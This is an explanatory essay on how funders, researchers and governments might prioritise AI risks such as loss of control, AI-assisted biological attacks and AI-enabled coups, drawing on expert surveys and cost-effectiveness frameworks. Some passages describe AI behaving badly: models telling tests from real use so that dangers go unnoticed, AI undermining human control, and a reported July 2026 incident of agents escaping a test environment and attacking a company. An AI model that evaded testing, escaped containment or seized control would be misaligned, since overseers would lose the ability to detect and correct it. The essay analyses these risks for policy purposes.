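# Choosing which AI risks to work on when their size and timing are uncertain

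## The choice of target and the terms it needs

Prioritisation of AI risks is the choice of which possible harms from artificial intelligence to work on first, when there isn't enough money, time or skilled people to work on them all. Governments, charitable funds, companies and individual researchers all make this choice without good figures for how likely each harm is, how bad it would be or when it would come.

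A hypothetical fund has 10 million dollars to spend and is considering three risks, one of which is loss of control over AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People in the field call the most severe version AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

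Another candidate is an AI-assisted biological attack, in which someone uses an AI system's knowledge of pathogens and laboratory methods to make and release a disease. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies put extra safeguards on models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The remaining candidate is a seizure of power by a small group using AI. As Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains, even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them and obeyed a single leader would remove that check.

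The fund could put everything into one of these risks, split the money, or pay for something that bears on all three.

### Targets, interventions and shared causes

A target is the risk, scenario or cause of risk that somebody wants a piece of work to change. An intervention is the work itself, such as a research programme, a law or a grant. Funders can only pay for interventions, and one target can have many. For example, Forethought recommends several interventions against coups. It recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve one person or group) and secure the models even against the developers' own senior executives. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. The fund doesn't buy military AI, but it could pay lawyers to draft the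 procurement rules.

The target and the intervention need separate names because one can be a bad choice even when the other is a good one. A grave risk may have no effective intervention that the funder can afford. A good intervention may also address a risk its funder didn't have in mind. For example, an audit designed to find loyalties that a chief executive planted in an AI model might also find goals that nobody planted, in which case it would also address loss of control.

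Some work targets a cause that several risks share. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. They rated "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states, among the five most severe risks. A race does harm indirectly, through the unsafe systems that developers release in a hurry. A condition like this, which raises several risks without being the final harm, is called a risk factor. Bengio and colleagues describe pressure on those who deploy AI to spend less on safeguards, which could raise the risk of loss of control. Forethought expects competition to push armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons in a rush, which could raise the risk of coups.

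So a fund that managed to slow the race might lower at least two of its three risks at once. An intermediate target is anything worth changing because doing so lowers one or more final risks. Working on such a target can reduce several risks, but more steps have to succeed before a grant reduces harm. A list that includes both the race and its consequences can also count the same deaths twice.

### Probability, severity and value

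Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and insists that both probability and severity be tied to a scenario, a stated chain of events from a hazard to a harm. In the biological case, the hazard is a model that can explain a laboratory procedure, and the harm is the deaths. For one to lead to the other, an attacker must have a laboratory and materials and carry out a successful release. The paper objects that most published measurements of AI risk cover only the hazard, by scoring what a model can do, and leave out the rest of the chain.

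An invented river town is enough to show the four quantities that the fund needs.

- Probability is how likely an event is within a stated period. The river has a 1 in 50 chance of flooding the town in any year.
- Severity is how much harm the event does if it happens. A flood would kill 200 people.
- Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and then added up. The town loses 200 × 1/50 = 4 lives a year on average.
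- Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of money or labour, given what people already spend. A first million dollars on the dyke cuts the chance to 1 in 100 and saves two lives a year on average; a second million cuts it only to 1 in 125 and saves 0.4.

If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$, the expected loss is $\sum_i p_i s_i$, and the marginal value of a dollar is how much that dollar lowers the sum.

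The two measures can favour different risks. After the first million, the flood still threatens two lives a year and may remain the largest danger in town, but the next million does only a fifth as much good as the first. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, ISO 31000, a widely used risk management standard, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then spend in proportion to expected harm. A town following that advice would keep spending on the dyke even if a cheap repair elsewhere saved more people.

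Philanthropists often estimate marginal value from a problem's importance, its tractability (how much of the risk a given proportional increase in effort removes) and its neglectedness (how little effort others put into it). According to the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project.

### Catastrophes, dates and unknown odds

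A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large harm, and the threshold varies by source. Saeri and colleagues set it at, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. They concede that these thresholds may not be equally severe, since the permanent entrenchment of an authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

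Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A biological attack that killed two million people would be a catastrophe by the threshold above, but humanity would very probably recover. A coup might kill few people and still count as existential, because its leaders could use AI to hold power indefinitely and perhaps extend it over the rest of the world, as Forethought argues. Two funds that agree on the facts can therefore rank the same three risks differently if one goes by deaths and the other by permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

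The distinction also determines which figures can be compared. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, while their own panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. These estimates cover different events over different periods, so neither can be used to correct the other.

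Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as fully automated AI research, not of when it will cause harm. A coup using secretly loyal military systems requires AI that surpasses top human experts and an army that has deployed it. A biological attack may require only one malicious group and a model good enough to get the group past the steps where it would otherwise have failed, so the two dangers could arrive years apart.

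A danger's timing affects which work is worth starting. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives two reasons to favour near dangers: people see them more clearly, and only people working now can act on them in time. But later dangers may be larger, and capacity built now may draw in more effort by the time those dangers arrive.

The hardest term is deep uncertainty. An insurer with decades of records on house fires cannot tell which house will burn, but it has a good idea how many will. This is ordinary risk, with known odds. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: a model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or the values by which to judge the outcomes.

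The fund probably has all of these problems at once. Its advisers may disagree about how an AI system could escape control. Even if they settle that, they may give odds that differ by a large factor, and they can't measure how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent dictatorship. People disagree about whether a best guess is still good enough in such a case, so they use different decision rules.

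### A funder, a researcher and a government

Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility for a risk into who can address it, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Their expert panel assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable. The fund in the example has some ability to help, no legal duty and almost no direct influence on the outcome, so it is unusually free to choose its target.

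A funder needs to know where the next dollar does the most good, which depends on what other funders are doing. If a large foundation starts funding biosecurity next month, the value of the funder's own biosecurity grant changes even though the risk of an attack is the same. The value of a grant also depends on how many people can do the work. When only a few dozen specialists can do a certain kind of audit, a second grant may mostly raise their salaries.

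A researcher with specialized skills contributes years of work instead of dollars, and can't redirect them as easily. Suppose a virologist concludes that loss of control is the most valuable target of the three. She still has to consider how much she in particular would add there and how long she would need to retrain. If powerful AI is close, retraining may take most of the time available. The better target for her could easily be the one a funder would rank second.

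Skills sometimes apply more widely than job titles suggest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems in handling the risks of the most capable AI systems and names who is best placed to work on each. For modelling how these risks interact, it names biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists as well as the AI developers' own teams. The virologist could contribute to that work without becoming a computer scientist.

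A government can compel people to act, while a fund can only persuade them. A government is also responsible for the whole population, so it can hardly work on loss of control and ignore epidemics. It usually compares threats of all kinds. For example, the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe, plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood against impact. The grid helps officials see which risks are large, but it doesn't show how much more spending on each would achieve, so they need to estimate that separately before they set a budget.

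Governments face a further difficulty because their mistakes bind everyone. Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." The third risk, an AI-enabled coup, raises a different problem because Forethought counts heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI projects, among the people most likely to stage one. A private fund that assumes the government will handle this risk is relying on some of the people it has reason to worry about, so funders outside government seem to have good reason to consider this target carefully.

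### Why size and timing are so uncertain for AI

Unlike floods and house fires, the worst outcomes from AI have left no records. Ziosi and colleagues say that the lack of relevant historical data makes it harder to measure loss of control. Without such data, analysts may have to rely on expert judgement, but the limits of this technique for frontier AI remain underexplored.

There is more evidence about some of the three risks than others. There have been many coups, and some succeeded with only a few battalions, but those battalions were made up of people, and the new danger is that a coup might not need them. Past epidemics show what a disease can do, but not how much a chatbot helps a novice, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold attackers back.

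Engineers can estimate the reliability of a bridge partly from its design. Touzet and colleagues explain that AI developers can't do the same for a model, because they fit its internal values to data and so have no complete blueprint of its logic. Observing a model in the laboratory gives only limited assurance about how it will behave elsewhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

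Meanwhile, AI abilities keep changing. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task that AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of control would require. Such a judgement should always be dated, because at that rate task length nearly triples in ten months. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically as AI speeds up AI research.

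Experts who read the same evidence disagree about the risk that AI systems will undermine human control. Some think that the systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. A new test result might settle the question of ability without settling the other two, which is part of why rapid progress has not produced agreement.

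### The order of the decision

The fund still has to choose, because leaving the 10 million dollars in the bank is also a choice. Its staff can begin by listing the risks and roughly estimating their sizes. They then have to ask whether the largest risk deserves the next dollar, because spending it on a smaller one that few others work on may do more good. After that, they have to decide how much weight to give to scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soon, and which tasks to leave to people who will know more in ten years.

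After making those judgements, the staff can compare direct work on each risk with work on causes the risks share, and with preparation for response and recovery. By then they will also see how much their answer depends on probabilities that nobody trusts, and can choose a decision rule accordingly. Finally, they divide the money and write down their signposts, the observable facts that would make them revise the plan.

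## Listing the risks and estimating their size

The fund began with three risks that its staff happened to know about. Comparing risks requires a more careful list, in which every entry covers the same period, uses the same threshold of harm and assumes the same effort by everyone else. The entries should also be the same kind of thing. A list of "a pandemic", "a race between developers" and "AI systems that can deceive" mixes a harm, a cause and an ability, so it makes little sense to ask which is largest.

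Most organisations borrow a list of risks rather than write their own. One large catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Its compilers found that most of these risks fitted into 24 categories, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri and colleagues used those categories to survey 272 experts, in one of the few attempts to put many different AI risks on a single scale.

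The fund can use the list, but it can't simply copy the numbers, because none of the fund's three risks has its own category. A biological attack belongs under "weapons and cyberattacks", along with malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear arms. Loss of control falls partly under "AI misalignment" (systems acting against human goals or values) and partly under "dangerous capabilities". A coup belongs under "power centralisation", which also covers companies that keep most of the wealth AI creates.

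### The June 2026 Delphi study

This survey was a Delphi study, meaning that experts answered anonymously in repeated rounds. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. To take part, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

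For each risk, an expert had 100 percentage points to distribute over five levels of harm during the next five years. For deaths and money, the levels were as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
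| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale had similar descriptions for eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, the environment and democratic norms. So an expert who put 20 points on the top level was estimating a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which might not have involved any deaths.

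The experts did this once for a world in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a world in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The next table gives the results for the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment. The last column is calculated from the published, rounded figures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall, in percentage points | Share of the chance removed |
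|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 10 | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 9 | About 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 7 | About 40% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | About 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 10 | About 60% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% | 3 to 8 | Unclear |

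The ranking of the leading risks is fairly uncertain. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, followed by power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Their estimated chances of catastrophe differ somewhat more, and show, for example, that false information's high average comes more from moderate harms than from disasters. But most of the intervals overlap heavily. They also describe only how much the panel's average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, therefore doesn't mean that the true chance of catastrophe has a 95% probability of being in that range.

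The ranking changed again when the same experts chose the three risks that worried them most, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, and power centralisation came second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may find risks outside their own field more vivid, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

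### What the fall under mitigation measures

With pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Three of these were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

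These falls do not measure tractability. A funder cannot conclude from them that work on the race between developers would remove more than half of the danger, or that power centralisation is hard to reduce. One panel member did call power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", though, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

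However, tractability is the risk removed relative to the effort added, and nobody told the experts how much effort to imagine. One may have pictured a licensing law with inspectors, and another some voluntary tests. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a figure such as a share of national income would mean little to the experts but still anchor their answers. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

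Even the tendency of larger risks to fall further has several possible explanations. The experts may believe that those risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way. Or it may be simple arithmetic, since a risk at 21% has more room to fall than one at 11%. Saeri and colleagues say that they can't tell these explanations apart with their study design. Expressing each fall as a share of the original chance corrects for some of the arithmetic and changes the order. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie in percentage points, but competitive dynamics falls by a clearly larger share. The fund could reasonably ask, therefore, what the experts thought would slow the race, but it would be a mistake to divide 10 million dollars in proportion to the last column.

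### Surveys of extinction and takeover

Answers to surveys about worse outcomes over longer periods vary much more. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. In the survey a year earlier, the mean answer to the same question was 16.2% and the median 5%.

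The mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers, 26%, put the risk at 25% or more. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people, and about a tenth responded. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, since AI Impacts drew its names from journals and conferences where those companies now publish less. The question has no end date, and it combines extinction with loss of power, so the answers don't give a separate figure for either outcome.

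The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a more precisely defined event: AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on when such systems are expected to arrive.

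Even the 1% is about a twentieth of what the Delphi panel gave for dangerous capabilities over a similar period. The threshold explains part of the difference, because a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, while the Delphi scale's top level starts at a million deaths or a large enough financial loss. The choice of experts may also contribute. Saeri and colleagues note that superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, often give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do. Nobody has put both questions to the same people, so it's unclear how much each explanation contributes.

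Superforecasters aren't always the calmer group, though. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Yet in an October 2025 YouGov poll of American adults, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. These results seem inconsistent, since the public rated the end of humanity likely and a much smaller disaster unlikely. The samples differ and the poll set no deadline, but a more probable explanation is that people who answer "somewhat likely" are expressing concern rather than estimating a probability. In any case, the 53% is a share of people, so it can't be compared with a 10% chance of extinction.

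People who choose to engage with AI risk tend to give high estimates of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, before the discussion at a 2026 Harvard event, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to self-selection and partly to the new wording, which asked about "unimpeded" AI advances.

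Individual insiders' estimates vary as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years is above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures show what some informed people believe, but averaging them would be meaningless because their periods and conditions differ.

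*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the latest median among AI researchers, but it is weak confirmation because language models learn from text that people wrote, including much discussion of earlier surveys.

For the fund, the researchers' median of 10% and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2% to 10% by 2100 are probably the best starting points, though they cover different events. The audience and insider figures show that much higher estimates have serious defenders, but they come from people who weren't selected to be representative. The large expert surveys also all predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí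 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. It is unknown whether the experts would answer differently now.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

Some organisations avoid probabilities altogether. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference's AI committee, sorts risks into broad areas such as crime, misinformation and failures of critical systems, and places particular situations on a grid. One axis is urgency, which combines how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. The other is potential consequences, which combines the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm.

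Each quarter of the grid has its own response:

- For urgent situations with local effects, such as a wave of fraud with cloned voices, the report recommends quick reporting and containment.
- For effects that build up slowly across society, such as changes in employment, it recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment.
- For urgent situations whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous abilities before release, and ways for people to take over or shut the system down afterwards.
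- For the rest, routine management and periodic review are enough.

This is a sensible way to choose a type of response. It also shows that one category can contain very different situations, and that a situation can move between categories as AI systems spread or safeguards improve. The World Internet Conference states that the judgements are qualitative and use no numerical thresholds.

But the grid leaves out most of what the fund needs to choose between risks. Neither axis measures how probable a future disaster is, so a one-in-ten danger and a one-in-ten-thousand danger can fall in the same quarter if both would spread quickly and be irreversible. Like the United Kingdom's risk register, the grid also doesn't show what more spending would achieve. Loss of control and an AI-assisted epidemic would both probably fall in the quarter for testing before release, which gives the fund no reason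 to prefer one to the other. The grid only partly covers the third candidate, a coup, because the report excludes military uses of AI and a coup may well depend on them.

Urgency is also hard to judge for something that has never happened. Counting present harm makes frequent misuse look more urgent. A World Internet Conference report cites a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Changes in press coverage and collection methods affect this count, according to the report. Even an accurate count would provide little evidence about the risk of a takeover, which might produce few incidents beforehand. Analysts who agree on every incident so far will still disagree about whether loss of control is urgent if they disagree about how much time is left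 to intervene.

### Errors in categories and estimates

Broadening a category can never make it less probable. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranks near the top of the Delphi list at 21%, but it covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as malware. If it were split into four equally likely parts that never occurred together, each would come to roughly 5% and fall towards the bottom of the list, although the total risk would be unchanged. If splitting or merging categories changes the ranking, that is a sign that their breadth is distorting it. A fund can check for this by dividing its top entry into the scenarios it would pay to prevent and comparing those with entries of similar breadth.

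Overlap between entries is harder to remove. Saeri and colleagues explain that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers the abilities themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. They accept that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. An analyst can find such overlaps by describing one concrete disaster and counting the entries it would fall under. If there is more than one, the probabilities of those entries can't be added.

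Combining the probabilities of the 18 risks as if they were independent can greatly overstate the chance of a catastrophe. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. If they were instead 18 descriptions of the same possible catastrophe, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't estimate this joint probability and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

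Listing both a cause and its effects is a special case of overlap, as with the race between developers. The Delphi list likewise includes governance failure alongside the harms that better rules would prevent. An entry is a cause if it does harm by bringing about another entry. It may still be an excellent target, but the fund should put it in a separate column.

The thresholds for different kinds of harm can distort a ranking just as badly. The Delphi scale treats more than a million deaths as equivalent to 100 billion dollars in losses, which implies an exchange rate of 100,000 dollars per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller event equates 50 deaths with the same 100 billion dollars, or 2 billion dollars per death. Neither group meant to put a price on a life, but the choice of scale affects how large a risk of financial losses looks compared with a risk of deaths.

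The choice of threshold also matters. In a pilot, the Delphi researchers first set the threshold for financial catastrophe at 10 billion dollars, then raised it to 100 billion after finding that some risks already exceeded the lower figure every year. Political harms are even harder to place. On the final scale, an authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", the same level as up to a million deaths, and becomes "catastrophic" only if democracy collapses globally or the regime is locked in. An analyst can check whether a threshold affects the ranking of risks by moving it and seeing if the order changes. A more direct solution is to report deaths, money and political damage separately, and let whoever makes the decision weigh them against each other.

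Finally, a panel's average summarises beliefs, not observed frequencies such as an insurer's record of house fires. An average of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which a fifth are certain of disaster and the rest think it impossible. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralisation. Some experts had also nominated themselves, and all rated only their own fields, so the panel may lean towards concern. Agreement between rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts had read one another's answers. The averages still carry some information, but an analyst should treat 21% and 17% as roughly the same size until there is better evidence than a panel's that they differ.

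### How values change the ranking

The fund's ranking also depends on what its staff value. Suppose, as an invented example, that the staff roughly guess there is a 4% chance of a biological attack with a very large death toll in the next ten years, a 1% chance of loss of control and a 2% chance of an AI-enabled coup.

The staff also guess the consequences of each event. An attack would kill 10 million people on average, and 1 in 2,000 such attacks would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. AI systems that escaped control would kill an average of 20 million people within the decade. The average is not higher because in most cases they would leave people alive but powerless. Half of these cases would be permanent. A coup would kill a million people, and 1 in 10 coups would lead to a permanent dictatorship.

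Some outcomes might be worse than extinction, such as a regime that tortures huge numbers of people for centuries. The staff guess that 1 in 20 coups and 1 in 50 losses of control would lead to suffering on that scale, and that a biological attack would not.

| Risk | Chance in ten years | Expected deaths in ten years | Chance of permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Chance of vast, lasting suffering |
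|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 4% | 400,000 | 0.002% | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1% | 200,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| AI-enabled coup | 2% | 20,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Someone who counts deaths this decade ranks the biological attack first, with twice the expected deaths of loss of control. Someone who counts the long-term future ranks loss of control first and the biological attack last by a wide margin. Someone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering ranks the coup first. More research on the probabilities wouldn't necessarily lead these three people to agree.

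Two people with different values might still happen to choose the same target. If 1 in 100 losses of control killed all 8 billion people within the decade, those cases alone would account for 800,000 expected deaths, twice the figure for the biological attack. Someone who cares only about the next ten years would then choose the same target as someone who cares about the long future. A disagreement over priorities may therefore be about values or about how often a loss of control would kill everyone quickly, and it is worth finding out which.

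Estimates that count the long future depend largely on people who may never be born, and some people think that preventing their existence harms nobody. They can still count the deaths of everyone now alive, but in cases where people survive under AI rule, loss of control exceeds other risks by much less. Those who do count future people have to estimate how likely a takeover or a dictatorship would be to last.

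The suffering-focused ranking rests on the least evidence. If 1 in 100 coups led to vast suffering instead of 1 in 20, coups would only tie with loss of control. Surveys seldom ask about such outcomes. The Delphi scale had no category for harm to animals or to AI systems that might be able to suffer. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings for AI welfare, but they warn that its low scores don't necessarily mean experts thought it unimportant, because many couldn't fit the question to the scale. A funder focused on suffering will therefore have to make its own estimates, which will probably be rougher than its others.

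## Whether the largest risk should be the target

A fund that has ranked its risks by size still has to decide whether to fund work on the largest. To set aside the dispute over values, suppose the fund's staff agree to count only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover, and to treat them all as equally bad. They guess the chance of each this century and add up what everyone else spends on preventing it. The figures are invented and replace the staff's earlier ten-year guesses.

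| Risk | Chance this century | Current spending by others |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | $200 million |
| Biological attack | 4% | $40 million |
| AI-enabled coup | 3% | $10 million |

The fund has 10 million dollars to add.

### The case for loss of control

The simplest argument for targeting the largest risk applies when the staff have no reason to think that one risk is easier to reduce than another. They might then expect the same effort to remove the same share of each. If 10 million dollars removes 1% of whichever risk it is spent on, it reduces the risk of loss of control by 0.10 percentage points, of biological attacks by 0.04 and of coups by 0.03. On that assumption, the reduction is proportional to the size of the risk, so spending on the largest risk always achieves the largest reduction.

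The largest risk may also be the hardest to reduce, which would weaken the case for targeting it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 EA Forum essay, gives a reason to think that most problems should differ in tractability by a factor of 100 at most, which would limit the force of this objection. The essay's baseline is a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving each time they double the resources they put into it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, for the same chance. Few problems that anyone seriously considers are that hard. With a thousand times the resources, the essay suggests, humanity would have a far better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and important problems like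 that are rare.

The essay compares a rough estimate of 0.1% for existential risk from nuclear war in the next century with the 30% that many AI alignment researchers give for AI, which is 300 times larger. Someone who accepts both figures but prefers to work on nuclear war because it is more tractable is making a strong claim about how intractable AI risk is.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a very large risk as too difficult. But tractability here means progress per doubling of the work, and doubling the work costs more for some risks than for others. It would cost 200 million dollars for loss of control and 10 million for coups. That is a 20-fold difference in cost, while the fund's risks differ in size by a factor of about three.

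### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework also has a quantitative version. According to *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed it in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented it. It gives each factor a unit:

- Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
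- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources solves.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar represents.

Multiplying the three cancels the units and gives the good done per extra dollar. For coups, removing 1% of the risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. If doubling effort removes a tenth of the risk, the first 1% of extra money removes about 0.14% of it. An extra million dollars increases spending on coup prevention by 10%, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points (0.03 × 0.14 × 10). For loss of control, an extra million increases spending by only 0.5% and lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.007 percentage points.

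*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this multiplication is true by definition, so it gives the right answer whatever the returns to spending look like. Using it to predict the results of future work requires an assumption, usually that importance and tractability stay the same as spending increases. Each doubling of resources then achieves as much as the last, so total progress grows with the logarithm of resources. Most of the case against automatically choosing the largest risk depends on these logarithmic returns.

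### Where the logarithm comes from

Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from ignorance about how hard a problem is. If a problem can't be partly solved, spending achieves nothing until it reaches some amount $D$, which solves the whole problem. Spending beyond $D$ adds nothing, so anyone who knew $D$ would see the returns as a single step.

For many research problems, people don't know $D$ even to the nearest factor of ten. They may have no reason to think that it lies between 10 and 20 million dollars rather than between 100 and 200 million. If every doubling within some range is equally likely to contain the threshold, the chance of having solved the problem after spending $z$ is

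$$P(z) = \frac{\ln(z/a)}{\ln(b/a)},$$

where $a$ is the lowest plausible cost and $b$ the highest. Suppose that the range runs from 1 million to 1 billion dollars. It contains about ten doublings, so each has about a one in ten chance of bringing the solution. The chance gained from one more dollar is the slope of this curve, $1/(z \ln(b/a))$, which halves whenever spending doubles.

An all-or-nothing problem doesn't by itself contradict logarithmic returns. The real curve is a step, but people who don't know where the step is should expect a smooth curve. A one in ten chance of removing a whole risk also lowers the expected risk as much as removing a tenth of it for certain.

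A whole field can show the same pattern in hindsight. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt models a field as many separate problems that vary in difficulty by several factors of ten, with benefits largely unrelated to difficulty. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, those costing about 10 million dollars each yield roughly as much in total as those costing about 1 million, but cost ten times as much. Progress per dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The pattern is similar if researchers always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost, so it can arise even when they choose well.

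There is some evidence of logarithmic returns in established fields. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same relation between scientific resources and first-rate discoveries. But drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons, as Cotton-Barratt admits, and deciding which discoveries are first-rate requires judgment. Nobody has comparable data on preventing catastrophes, so logarithmic returns are only a reasonable default for the fund.

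### The next 10 million dollars

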